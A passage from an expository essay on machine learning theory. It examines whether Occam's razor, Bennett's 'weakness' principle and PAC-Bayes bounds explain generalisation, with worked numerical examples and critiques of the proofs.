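Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, in a paper on the complexity and credibility of inferred models. Pearl restricted a language to hypotheses below a certain complexity and showed that a good fit from this restricted set was more credible. But Pearl calls the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis", in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. Any other set of the same size would have given identical results. Pearl adds that, more precisely, what matters is the number of ways the hypotheses can divide the sample, which is the count of labellings.

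Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-Style Bounds for Long Programs*, constructs such a set. He numbers all rules in some order and, given n examples, considers only those whose number is p^(p^p) for a prime p no larger than n. For 200 examples there are 46 such rules, and the chance that any of them fits all the examples despite an error rate above 5% is at most 46 × 0.95^200, or about 0.0016. Most of these rules are enormously long; the serial number for p = 5 already has 2,185 digits. If one of them fits the data, it has as good a guarantee as a short rule would.

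In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2020) turned the point into a parallel theorem. An Occam algorithm chooses from a certain number of the simplest hypotheses, while Herrmann's "anti-Occam" learner chooses from the same number of the most complex ones. Because the number of hypotheses is the same, so is the required number of examples. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, the new one would justify preferring complex ones. The two theorems are consistent with each other, so the mistake must be reading either as advice about complexity.

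Herrmann also questions whether any hypothesis in the restricted class will fit the sample. The learner doesn't know the target, so it cannot know that the target is among the simplest hypotheses. According to Herrmann, the usual argument therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the restricted class contains a hypothesis similar enough to the target to fit the sample. If that assumption holds for every restricted class of a given size, it also holds for a class of that size made up of the most complex hypotheses.

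### The response to Herrmann

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the anti-Occam learner is not well defined. A function can have infinitely many descriptions, each longer than the last, so there may be no most complex hypotheses to choose. Using only the shortest description of each function would solve this, but finding it is NP-hard for some classes. Shalizi disagrees in a later update, arguing that the anti-Occam learner is well defined but depends on how one represents the hypotheses, just as Occam algorithms do.

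Their reply about the target is stronger. An Occam algorithm's length limit depends on the length of the target's description, so the restricted class always includes the target. A learner that does not know this length can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits the data. It has no equivalent way to start from the most complex rules. Suppose a learner on 20 digits excludes only the million simplest functions, to make sure it keeps a complex target. Nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 functions remain, and the bound still requires about 14.5 million examples.

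This difference between the two learners is real, but it comes from having an ordered list with a beginning. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that any other discrete quantity with an obvious minimum could replace description length. Raising the limit also helps only if the target appears early in the list. Most functions of 20 digits have no description much shorter than the full table of 1,048,576 outputs, and once the limit is high enough to include them, the class contains almost every function.

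Herrmann also complained that the theorem does not prove the converse, that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm, which would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had proved this in 1990 for the many classes in which a rule plus a list of exceptions is still a rule in the class. In their result, the length of the returned hypothesis depended on the confidence required. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that the existence of an Occam algorithm does not make it better than other algorithms for the same class.

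They end up agreeing with Herrmann that Occam algorithms do not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true or accurate. They regard the algorithms as practical tools, and the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor as "decorative prose". They think the open question is why the data that people care about have simple structure, which suits learners that favour simple functions.

### A limited defence of the razor

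Sterkenburg accepts Pearl's point and defends a different claim, in which "simple" describes a whole class rather than a single hypothesis. A class is simple if its VC dimension is low. This measure has an advantage over description length, which changes with the language used. The VC dimension depends only on which labellings the class can produce, so describing or parametrising the functions differently does not change it. Redefining the inputs can change it, for instance by treating every pair of observations as one input.

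The defence starts from a theorem that covers noisy labels, where there may be no function that fits perfectly. The learner then picks the function with the fewest training errors. This is safe if the training error rates of all functions in the class are close to their true error rates at once. For 2^20 functions and a margin of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 3,833 examples at 99% confidence, about ten times as many as when some function fits perfectly. The theorem states that a class allows such a guarantee for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the VC dimension falls.

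Sterkenburg gives a means-ends argument that a person who wants this kind of guarantee should express what they already know about the problem as a class with the lowest VC dimension they can justify. The argument doesn't depend on the world being simple, and it doesn't imply that the best function in a simple class is any good.

The selected function's error is the error of the best function in the class plus the additional error from failing to find that function. The guarantee covers only the additional error, which is a serious limitation. A class with one function has VC dimension 0 and no additional error, but it is useless unless the function happens to be right. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, and says that the choice has to be based on prior knowledge, which is usually a reason to choose a larger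 class.

A learner can postpone part of the choice. Sterkenburg, in a 2025 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, examines structural risk minimisation, in which the learner fixes a sequence of classes and a weight for each, then trades fit against a penalty that rises with the VC dimension and falls with the weight. Postponing the choice means that the learner needs more examples. Suppose that class number k has 2^k functions, and that the learner allots it a share 2^(−k) of the allowed chance of failure. The learner then needs 647 examples to support a function from class 20 that fits the data, instead of the 370 it would need if it had chosen that class in advance. It must still choose the order of the classes in advance, and a list that began with Shalizi's long rules would give equally valid bounds.

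Sterkenburg also concedes that the advice to keep the class simple fits poorly with deep learning, which uses very rich classes. The seven-digit network of Valle Pérez and colleagues can express almost all of the 2^128 functions, so the bound requires 1,867 examples, although there are only 128 inputs. If such a network predicts well from 64 examples, the size of its class cannot explain its success.

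### What the number of surviving functions adds

The finite-class bound depends on the size of the class before training and the number of examples, but not on the size of the version space. With a class of 2^20 functions and 370 random examples, the guarantee is the same whether one function fits all the examples or a thousand do. It applies equally to every function that fits, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

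A learner that allows all functions of 20 digits has 2^1,048,206 functions left after 370 different examples, vastly more than the previous learner started with. But on every unseen input, half of these functions give one label and half give the other. Adding a 21st digit that has nothing to do with the labels squares the number of possible functions and more than squares the number that fit the data, but provides no more information about the target.

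Fixing a small class in advance thus gives a reason to trust a function that fits the data. A large number of fitting functions is not enough by itself, but a large share of the class would be a reason for trust, because when most functions in a class are bad, most of the class will rarely fit a random sample. PAC-Bayes bounds use this fact. For the unrestricted learner, only 1 in 2^370 of the functions it started with fit the data.

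## Weakness: preferring the hypothesis that rules out least

The finite-class bound gives a learner no way to choose among the functions that fit the data. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest hypothesis, the one with the largest extension. Bennett's 2023 paper summarizes the rule: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

The rule is different from preferring short explanations. A long statement can rule out very little, while a short one can rule out nearly everything, as in Bennett's example, "all things are blue crabs".

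### Statements, completions and tasks

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) starts with a set of possible states of the world. A "program" is a fact that holds in some of these states, and a vocabulary is a set of programs. A statement is any set of programs from the vocabulary that can all hold in the same state. A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its programs. A statement's extension is the set of its completions, including itself, and its weakness is the number of statements in that set.

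The following toy world has five states and a vocabulary of seven programs.

| State | Programs that hold |
|---|---|
| Penguin | penguin, beak, feathers |
| Canary | beak, feathers, flies, sings |
| Gull | beak, feathers, flies |
| Octopus | octopus, beak |
| Pillow | pillow, feathers |

These programs form 24 statements, counting the empty one. "Penguin and flies" is not a statement, because the two are never true together. "Penguin" has four completions: itself, and itself with "beak", "feathers" or both. "Beak and feathers" has five: itself, and itself with "penguin", "flies", "sings", or both "flies" and "sings". "Beak and feathers" is therefore the weaker statement.

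A task consists of inputs, which are statements that describe a situation, and correct outputs, which are some of the completions of those inputs. A hypothesis, which Bennett calls a policy or a model, is also a statement. It is correct for a task if, of all the completions of the inputs, it permits exactly the correct outputs.

Suppose the inputs are "penguin, beak and feathers", "octopus" and "pillow", and only the first is a correct output. The hypothesis "beak" fails because it permits the octopus, and "feathers" fails because it permits the pillow. "Penguin" is the shortest correct hypothesis, and "beak and feathers" is the weakest.

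Bennett calls a task the child of a larger task, its parent, if the parent has all of the child's inputs and more, and all of the child's correct outputs. Learning means choosing a hypothesis that is correct for the child and hoping it is also correct for the parent. The right hypothesis is "beak and feathers" if the parent adds the canary as a correct output, and "penguin" if the canary is incorrect.

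### A case where the shortest hypothesis is not the weakest

Bennett's own example has a vocabulary of eleven letters and a language of six statements. The inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}.

| Statement | Completes an input | Correct output | Permitted by {z} | Permitted by {j, k} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b c d e k | yes | no | no | no |
| a c d f j | no | – | no | no |
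| b d e g j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a c f h j k | no | – | no | yes |
| e f g h j k | no | – | no | yes |

Both {z} and {j, k} permit the two correct outputs and exclude the incorrect one, so both are correct. The shorter hypothesis, {z}, has an extension of 2, while {j, k} has an extension of 4. A learner that prefers short hypotheses picks {z}, and a learner that prefers weak ones picks {j, k}.

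The example omits most of the statements in its language. If several programs can hold together, any subset of them can too, so by Bennett's definition every subset of each of the six statements is also a statement. With these subsets included, {z} has 112 completions and {j, k} has 77, which reverses the ranking. The two hypotheses also no longer fit the same task, because {z} permits {a, b, z} and {j, k} does not.

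Bennett's general point still holds, because the shortest and weakest hypotheses differ even in the penguin example, which includes every statement. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) also compared the two rules in randomly generated worlds with complete languages and found that they led to different hypotheses in about 31% of tasks.

### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each operation takes four bits of input and gives four bits of output, so there are 16 correct strings of eight bits. A program deleted the same bit from every string, and the task was to restore it. The learner saw between 4 and 14 of the 16 examples, and found one weakest and one shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A trial succeeded only if the hypothesis permitted all 16 correct strings and no incorrect way of filling the gaps. Bennett ran between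 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

| Operation | Examples | Weakest: exactly right | Shortest: exactly right | Weakest: share of correct strings permitted | Shortest: share of correct strings permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 | .10 | .75 | .48 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 | .13 | .91 | .69 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 | .24 | .98 | .91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 | .01 | .74 | .58 |
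| Multiplication | 10 | .16 | .08 | .86 | .78 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 | .21 | .96 | .93 |

With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis was exactly right in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Guessing the missing bit in each of the two unseen strings would be right 25% of the time. With six examples, the two hypotheses did about equally well.

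Bennett reports that the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The fivefold ratio comes from multiplication with six examples, where the weakest generalised 5% of the time and the shortest 1%. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett describes the same results as a 110–500% improvement, but ratios of 1.1 to 5 are improvements of 10% to 400%.

The last two columns favour weak hypotheses by construction, because they measure how many correct strings a hypothesis permits and deduct nothing for incorrect ones. A hypothesis that permitted everything would score 1. The exact success rate does penalise incorrect strings, and the weakest hypotheses also score highest on it, so it is better evidence for Bennett's rule.

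A restriction on the hypotheses must have contributed to this success. Bennett describes the language as all propositional-logic expressions about eight bits. If the learner had searched all of them, the weakest one that fitted the data would have allowed both values of the missing bit in every unseen string, so it would have permitted every correct string but never been exactly right. In fact, with six examples of addition, the weakest hypotheses permitted only 75% of the correct strings and were exactly right 11% of the time. The search must have covered a narrower set, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing within that set, on two very regular targets.

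### What the optimality proof counts

Bennett also gives a proof meant to cover tasks in general. It assumes that all tasks are equally likely, an assumption Bennett defended in 2024 on the grounds that the environment does not favor one goal over another.

The proof considers the n outputs that could arise in the parent task but not in the child. The parent might newly require any of the 2^n subsets of these outputs. A hypothesis that permits k of the n outputs permits everything in 2^k of the subsets. Bennett takes 2^k/2^n as the probability that the hypothesis generalises, so each additional permitted output doubles this probability.

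For example, let A, B and C be the three new outputs. A hypothesis that permits A and B satisfies 4 of the 8 possible demands: nothing, A, B, and both A and B. A hypothesis that permits only A satisfies 2. The weaker hypothesis appears twice as likely to generalise.

But a hypothesis can survive a demand without being correct. If the parent demands only A, the hypothesis that permits A and B survives. If B could also arise in the parent, that hypothesis is incorrect by Bennett's definition, because it permits an incorrect output.

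The next count uses only Bennett's definitions, but it is not Bennett's own. Suppose A, B and C each belong to a separate new situation. Each situation can be absent from the parent task, present with its output correct, or present with its output incorrect, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible parent tasks.

| Correct new outputs | Number of tasks | Tasks where "A and B permitted" is correct | Tasks where "only A permitted" is correct |
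|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 8 |

Each hypothesis is correct for 8 of the 27 tasks, so the weaker one no longer has an advantage. Bennett requires a parent to have at least one new input, which removes one task from every count and leaves 7 of 26 for each hypothesis.

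The tie holds for any language. Once the situations are fixed, a hypothesis permits one set of outputs, and it is correct only if that set is the correct one. So every hypothesis that fits the child is correct for exactly one parent task per choice of situations. The tie also holds with partial credit. If all sets of correct outputs are equally likely, each new output is correct half the time, so permitting it is right as often as excluding it.

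The same problem arises when Bennett extends the formula to the extreme case of a learner with no data. Bennett concludes that the best hypothesis is then the empty statement, which permits everything. The formula gives the empty statement a probability of 1 of generalising to any task, but in the penguin example it fails because it permits the octopus and the pillow.

### The corrected proof

In the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits Nora Belrose with pointing out a related error, which is that the original proof miscounted the tasks. The corrected proof in the thesis counts two tasks as one if they have the same correct outputs.

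In the example, this makes each row of the table count as one task, regardless of the number in its second column. A hypothesis gets credit for a row if it is correct for at least one task in that row. The hypothesis that permits A and B gets credit for four rows and the one that permits only A for two, which restores the original ratio.

The ratio returns only because the grouping ignores how often each hypothesis is correct within a row. When A is the only correct new output, the weaker hypothesis is correct for two of the four tasks and the stronger one for all four. Bennett argues that tasks with the same correct outputs have the same goal in different circumstances. But the circumstances matter here, because the weaker hypothesis fails whenever B's situation arises. The thesis also still defines the uniform distribution over tasks, not over these groups.

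Another step in the corrected proof is that any policy correct for a parent task is also correct for its children. Bennett's definitions allow counterexamples. Let the parent contain all three situations, with A and B correct. A task that contains only the situations of A and B, with only A correct, meets the definition of a child. The hypothesis that permits A and B is correct for the parent but not for this child.

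Bennett argues separately that weakness is necessary. A hypothesis cannot be correct if it permits fewer outputs than there are correct ones, and a weaker hypothesis is less likely to fail this way because it permits more outputs. However, it is also more likely to permit an incorrect one.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem that seems to contradict Bennett's result. If all target functions are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training data. The tied votes among the 32 functions of three digits are a small example of this. Bennett also assumes a uniform distribution, but concludes that one way of choosing hypotheses is better than all others.

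The two results differ because they measure success differently. Wolpert counts an error whenever the learner's output differs from the target's. Bennett's proof counts an error when a hypothesis excludes an output that the task requires, but not when it permits a wrong one. A hypothesis can therefore always improve by permitting more outputs. If the proof instead uses Bennett's own definition of correctness, which is stricter, the result is the tie that Wolpert's theorem would suggest.

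Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson replied to the no-free-lunch theorems in 2024. They argued that real data are far from uniformly distributed, though they did not dispute the mathematics. Real datasets have a lot of structure, so they can be described briefly, and neural networks favour functions with short descriptions. One general-purpose learner can therefore do well on many kinds of real problem, even though it has no advantage when performance is averaged over all conceivable problems.

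Bennett could make a similar reply in defense of weakness. If the correct outputs in real tasks tend to be those that weak hypotheses permit, choosing weak hypotheses will work, as it did for addition. But that condition needs empirical evidence, which a uniform distribution over tasks can't provide.

### Exchangeable demands

A newer theorem in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* states that weakness is minimax-optimal (it gives the best worst-case result) under "exchangeable demands". A demand is a set of outputs that a future task requires. Roughly, demands are exchangeable if their probabilities depend on how much they require, not on which unseen outputs.

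In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) renames weakness "freedom" and summarises the theorem: the larger the part of a policy's extension that lies outside what the learner has observed, the more likely the policy is to generalise, except in degenerate cases where the probability stays the same. This is plausible if generalising means permitting every output that a future task requires. If all unseen outputs are equally likely, a larger permitted region is more likely to contain all the required ones.

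The same paper proves a finite version that makes the test explicit. The test draws a random non-empty set of required outputs for each new input, independently of the others. If there are r possible outputs and a hypothesis permits a of them, it permits all the required outputs with probability (2^a − 1)/(2^r − 1). The product of these probabilities over all new inputs is the hypothesis's chance of passing the whole test, and it is exactly proportional to the hypothesis's weakness. Bennett states that this test "does not penalise extra unseen outputs", and that exact correctness would require a rule about which outputs are forbidden.

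The 2026 theorem avoids the earlier error because it is about compatibility with future demands, but it leaves the 2023 claim about correct hypotheses unproved. If the language allows it, the best hypothesis by this test permits every output on every new input, so it is compatible with future demands with probability 1 but predicts nothing.

Which hypothesis is more likely to survive also depends on how demands arise. Suppose there are four new inputs with six possible outputs each. One hypothesis permits two outputs for each input, which contributes a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to its weakness. Another permits all six outputs for one input and a single output for each of the others, which contributes a factor of 63. The first is more likely to survive independent non-empty demands. But if the demand is a random set drawn from all 24 input–output pairs, survival depends only on the total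 number of permitted pairs. The first hypothesis permits eight and the second nine, so the second is twice as likely to survive. Bennett acknowledges that pooling the demands this way can reverse the ranking.

Unequal probabilities can also make the weaker hypothesis less likely to survive. Suppose a future task requires A with probability 0.9, and B and C with probability 0.1 each, all independently. A hypothesis that permits only A survives if the task requires neither B nor C, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A hypothesis that permits only B and C has the larger extension, but it survives only if the task does not require A, which has probability 0.1.

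In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett used simulations to test how much such inequality matters. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, the weakest policy was always the best choice. When each constraint had its own random probability, the weakest policy was the best choice about 92% of the time and the shortest about 70%. In this unequal case, choosing the weakest policy lost 0.2 bits on average and choosing the shortest lost 7.3, where each bit lost halves the odds of generalising. The rule therefore still works well under some inequality, at least when the probabilities are random and unrelated to the policies.

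A test that doesn't penalize a hypothesis for permitting extra outputs can suit some practical problems. Suppose a new output is correct with probability r, and wrongly excluding it is c times as bad as wrongly permitting it. Permitting it is the better choice when rc is greater than 1 − r. A plan that must stay compatible with unknown later requirements may have a high c, which favours weak hypotheses. For a classifier that must name the right label, wrongly excluding an output is usually no worse than wrongly permitting one.

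### Popper's opposite preference

Karl Popper held nearly the reverse view. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that a theory is better the more it rules out, because it is then easier to refute and gives us more information about the world. In one of his examples, the claim that all planets move in circles rules out more than the claim that they move in ellipses, since every circle is an ellipse but not every ellipse is a circle. Popper would have scientists test the claim about circles first and give it up if observations contradict it, whereas Bennett's rule selects ellipses as long as both claims fit.

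Popper and Bennett agree about the probabilities in this case. If the claim about circles is true, so is the claim about ellipses, so the weaker claim cannot be less probable. Popper concluded that scientists should not aim for high probability, because the easiest way to get it is to claim very little. Bennett aims for a hypothesis that new cases will not contradict, and by that standard claiming little is an advantage.

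The logical argument for weakness applies only when one hypothesis implies the other. For example, "all planets move in ellipses" and "all planets are made of rock" don't imply each other, so one isn't more probable than the other just because it has more completions.

### Whether extension size depends on the language

Bennett's main objection to simplicity is that description length depends on the language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes this precise for finite classes of hypotheses. Whatever positive probabilities someone assigns to the hypotheses, there is a code in which shorter descriptions correspond to higher probabilities, to within a factor of two. For example, hypotheses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can have codes of one, two and three binary digits. If each digit halves the probability, these lengths correspond to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. So the advice to prefer short hypotheses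 means little until someone has chosen the code.

In a related argument, Bennett considers a vocabulary that contains every possible program. For any statement, there is then a single program that holds in the same states, so every hypothesis has a version of length one and length can't distinguish between them. In practice short rules do tend to generalise well, which Bennett attributes to the limits on real vocabularies. The thesis gives the example of building a language from only 100 words. Anyone would choose widely useful words such as "hot" over narrow ones such as "sultry", so weak statements would end up with short forms, and simplicity would accompany good generalisation without causing it.

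In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett contrasts this with weakness, a count that "does not depend on the choice of encoding". But extension size also depends on the vocabulary. In the penguin example, "beak and feathers" has five completions and "penguin" has four. If the vocabulary loses the word "sings", "beak and feathers" has three completions, while "penguin" still has four. The animals, the task and the correct hypotheses stay the same, but the weakest hypothesis changes. Mitchell's ordering does not have this problem, because every penguin in the example has a beak and feathers whichever words are available.

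Weakness can also change while the vocabulary stays the same. "Penguin" and "penguin with a beak" both hold only for the penguin, but the first has four completions and the second has two. This affects Bennett's claim, in the argument about the full vocabulary, that a statement and the single program that replaces it have the same extension. They do not, by the definition of a completion, because the single program is a completion of itself but not of the original statement. Replacing two programs with a single new one that holds in the same states doubles the number of completions. Bennett's *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* uses the fact that two statements with equal extensions must be the same statement.

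Counting states instead of statements gives the same result however the hypotheses are phrased. "Penguin" holds in one of the five states and "beak and feathers" in three. But the result then depends on how finely the states are divided, just as the count for Aldo's "sunny" and "warm" depended on the number of temperatures.

Bennett answers that the body or machine determines the vocabulary, which consists of the distinctions it can make. Bennett calls this its embodied language. This answer is reasonable in principle for an animal with fixed senses, although nobody has a list of those distinctions. For a computer model, a researcher has to decide what to count. Bennett accepts this, writing that changing the language changes the numerical value of freedom and that comparisons need one fixed language.

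The objection to description length therefore also applies to weakness. Weakness is still invariant under changes of parameters, but only once the language is fixed.

### What a trained network permits

Even with a fixed language, weakness cannot distinguish between ordinary neural network classifiers if a completion is a full string made of an input and its output. A classifier gives one output for every input, so it permits exactly one string per input. For example, each of the 256 functions of three binary digits permits eight strings, so all of them are equally weak.

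The formula in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* gives the same result. It calculates weakness by multiplying one factor per input, 2^*a* − 1, where *a* is the number of outputs the hypothesis permits for that input. A function permits one output per input, so every factor is 1, and all 32 functions consistent with the three training examples used earlier have a weakness of 1. With two possible outputs, each has a chance of (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243, of surviving the demands on the five unseen inputs. A rule that permits both outputs on all five has a weakness of 243 and always survives, but it does not classify those inputs.

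Gabriel Simmons questioned whether Bennett's formalism can handle problems with several classes. Bennett replies in the thesis that the class label can be one more program in the statement. This lets the formalism describe such problems, but it does not make one classifier weaker than another, because each still assigns one label to each input.

Using the network's probabilities instead of its final answer creates the opposite problem. Softmax, the usual last step in a classifier or language model, gives every output a probability above zero. If any positive probability counts as permission, every such network permits every output, and they all tie again. Bennett recognises this and concludes that experiments need an output vocabulary and a rule, fixed in advance, for when an output counts as permitted.

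Bennett used such a rule in experiments with generative networks, which can produce different outputs for the same input. The networks had 12 possible kinds of output. For each test input, Bennett drew 240 samples and counted a kind as permitted if at least one sample fell within a set distance of its standard example. More samples or a larger distance could raise the count but not lower it. A kind that the network produces once in 1,000 samples has about a 21% chance of appearing among 240, so the count depends on how often the network produces each kind as well as on which kinds it can produce.

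*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, which compares 100 trained networks, defines weakness as the volume of completions compatible with the learned function. That volume can differ between two classifiers only if completions include something beyond the label that each gives to each input, so applying the definition to classifiers requires choosing what else counts as a completion. One option is to count the inputs that get output 1, as in the comparison of "x1" with "x1 and x2", but the ranking reverses if output 0 means "permitted".

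## Weighted counts: the probability that random parameters fit the data

A plain count adds one for every function that fits the training data, but random parameters produce some functions more often than others. Consider a perceptron on three binary digits with no bias term, where each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. All three weights are negative one time in eight, and the perceptron then gives 0 on every input. A uniform draw from the 256 possible functions would give this constant function only one time in 256. Parity, the function that gives 1 when an odd number of digits are 1, is also one of the 256, but no choice of weights makes the perceptron compute it.

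### Defining P(f) and P(S)

Let p(θ) be the probability density from which someone draws the parameters θ. The probability that they get the function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the setting θ computes f and 0 if it does not. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space that computes f, weighted by p.

Adding this up over the consistent functions gives

P(S) = Σ P(f), over every f that fits S.

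Each parameter setting computes exactly one function, so the sum counts no setting twice. If all functions in the class have the same probability, P(S) is the fraction of the class that fits the data. For the three examples used earlier, that fraction is 32/256 for the unrestricted class and 2/8 for the conjunctions.

The perceptron without a bias term illustrates the effect of weighting the functions unequally. It can compute four functions that fit the three examples. If the perceptron's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the probabilities are as follows.

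| Consistent function | P(f) | Share of P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| "x1" | 0.027 | 32% |
| "x1, or x3 without x2" | 0.021 | 25% |
| "x1, or x2 without x3" | 0.021 | 25% |
| "at least two of: x1, x2, not x3" | 0.015 | 18% |
| Total, P(S) | 0.083 | 100% |

All but the last of the four functions give 1 on the unseen input 101. The probability of a 1 is therefore 75% if the functions count equally and 82% if they are weighted.

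Bayesian statisticians call P(f) the prior probability of f and P(S) the marginal likelihood, or evidence. The posterior probability of a consistent function is P(f)/P(S), which is shown in the last column of the table. Training data remove functions from the sum but don't change the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain, so any preference among consistent functions comes from the prior.

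### The PAC-Bayes bound

The finite-class bound divides the allowed chance of failure, d, equally among the functions. A learner can instead divide it in proportion to P(f), as long as it fixes P before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every function that fits the m examples has an error of at most (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/d))/m. The bound is useful if one consistent function has a large P(f). In a big network, a vast number of functions may fit, each with a tiny probability, so the bound on each is weak.

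PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by considering a learner that picks a function at random. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) proved such guarantees for any prior on any set of functions. If the learner draws from the consistent functions in proportion to P(f), the guarantee depends on their total probability, P(S).

The core of the argument is short. As in the finite-class bound, a bad function, one with an error above e, fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − e)^m. Averaged over training sets, the bad functions that fit therefore have a total probability below (1 − e)^m. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/d times its average with probability at most d. So for all but a fraction d of training sets, the bad functions that fit have a total probability of at most (1 − e)^m/d. The learner's chance of drawing one of them is this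 total divided by P(S). Let g be the largest chance the learner will accept. Taking logarithms, it is enough that

−ln(1 − e) ≥ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/d) + ln(1/g)] / m.

This version requires the learner to choose e in advance, although P(S) becomes known only once the data arrive. Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove a theorem without that restriction:

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/d) + ln(1/g)] / (m − 1).

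The term ln(1/P(S)) is large when random parameters rarely fit the data. The term ln(1/d) allows for an unrepresentative training set, and ln(1/g) allows for an unlucky draw from the functions that fit the data. The left side is almost equal to the error when the error is small. With many examples, ln m and ln(1/g) matter little, so the error is at most roughly (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/d))/m.

The theorem assumes that there are two possible labels, that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs, and that some function in the class labels every input correctly. McAllester (2003) explains in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior describes how real targets arise, but that it is a good guarantee only if functions with high prior probability fit the data.

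The next table applies the exact formula to 1,000 examples, with d and g both 0.01.

| P(S) | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 3.0% |
| 2^−100 | 8.2% |
| 2^−300 | 20.1% |
| 2^−500 | 30.4% |
| 2^−1000 | 50.8% |

P(S) can be extremely small and still give a useful bound, because the bound depends on P(S) only through its logarithm. For example, a probability of 2^−100 is less than one in 10^30, but it still gives an error bound of about 8%.

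In the last row, all Boolean functions are equally probable. If the m examples are all different, each one halves the set of consistent functions, so P(S) = 2^−m whatever the labels are. The main term of the bound is then m ln 2/(m − 1), which is above ln 2 for any m, so the upper limit on the error is above 50%, the error expected from random guessing.

McAllester's 2003 theorem also covers learners that make some training errors. It bounds the average error under any distribution Q over functions by the average training error plus

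√([D(Q‖P) + ln(1/d) + ln m + 2] / (2m − 1)).

Here D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) when f is drawn from Q. If Q is the posterior over consistent functions, then Q(f) = P(f)/P(S) for each of them, so the divergence is ln(1/P(S)). The smaller P(S) is, the further the learner has to move from its prior to fit the data.

One can calculate this divergence for parameters or for functions. Valle Pérez and Louis prove that it is never larger for functions. In the earlier example with dials, 9 of the 64 equally likely settings compute "x1". If a learner ends at one particular setting among those nine, the divergence for settings is ln 64, about 4.2. The divergence for functions is ln(64/9), about 2.0, because it does not matter which of the nine settings the learner reached.

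### What the bound does not explain

P(S) is a product of m factors, one for each example. Each factor is the probability that a random function consistent with the earlier examples labels the next one correctly. For the conjunctions the factors are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and for the unrestricted class all three are 1/2. When the chance of a mistake is small, −ln P(S)/m is therefore close to the learner's average chance of a mistake over the whole sequence, whereas test error depends only on how the learner predicts after seeing all m examples.

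Valle Pérez and Louis use this fact to argue that the bound can be reasonably tight. If the error falls as m^−α, where m is the number of examples and α is between 0 and 1, then under some further assumptions the bound falls at the same rate and is about 1/(1 − α) times the error. For an error that falls as 1/√m, the bound is about twice the error.

For the same reason, a larger P(S) does not guarantee a lower error. Suppose one learner gives equal probability to the 2^50 parity functions of 50 digits, each of which checks whether an odd number of the digits in some subset are 1. If the target is one of them, 300 random examples almost certainly identify it. P(S) is then 2^−50, about 9 × 10^−16, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Suppose a second learner's prior happens to favour the target, so that a random function agrees with it on each input independently with probability 0.9. Its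 P(S) is 0.9^300, about 2 × 10^−14, which is 21 times as large, but it is still wrong on 10% of new inputs. With d and g at 0.01, the bound correctly limits the first learner's error to 15% and the second's to 14%, but the second learner has the lower limit despite its higher error.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) similarly concludes that a higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger generalisation guarantee, but that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to how well the networks generalise.

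Another gap is that people train networks by gradient descent instead of drawing them at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by informally assuming that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, samples the zero-error region of parameter space close to uniformly. A weaker assumption is enough for the 2020 theorem, because its bound holds for all but a fraction g of the posterior. If training never makes a function more than 1,000 times as likely as the posterior does, then with g set to 10^−5, training has at most a 1% chance of producing a function that violates the bound. This choice of g adds only 11.5 to the numerator. The theorem does not prove that training satisfies this condition.

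The theorem does not refer to simplicity either. A prior concentrated on complicated functions gives the same guarantee whenever those functions fit the data. To explain why a network generalises, we also need to know why random parameters fit real data with probability greater than 2^−m. That depends on which functions have a large P(f).

### Which functions random networks compute

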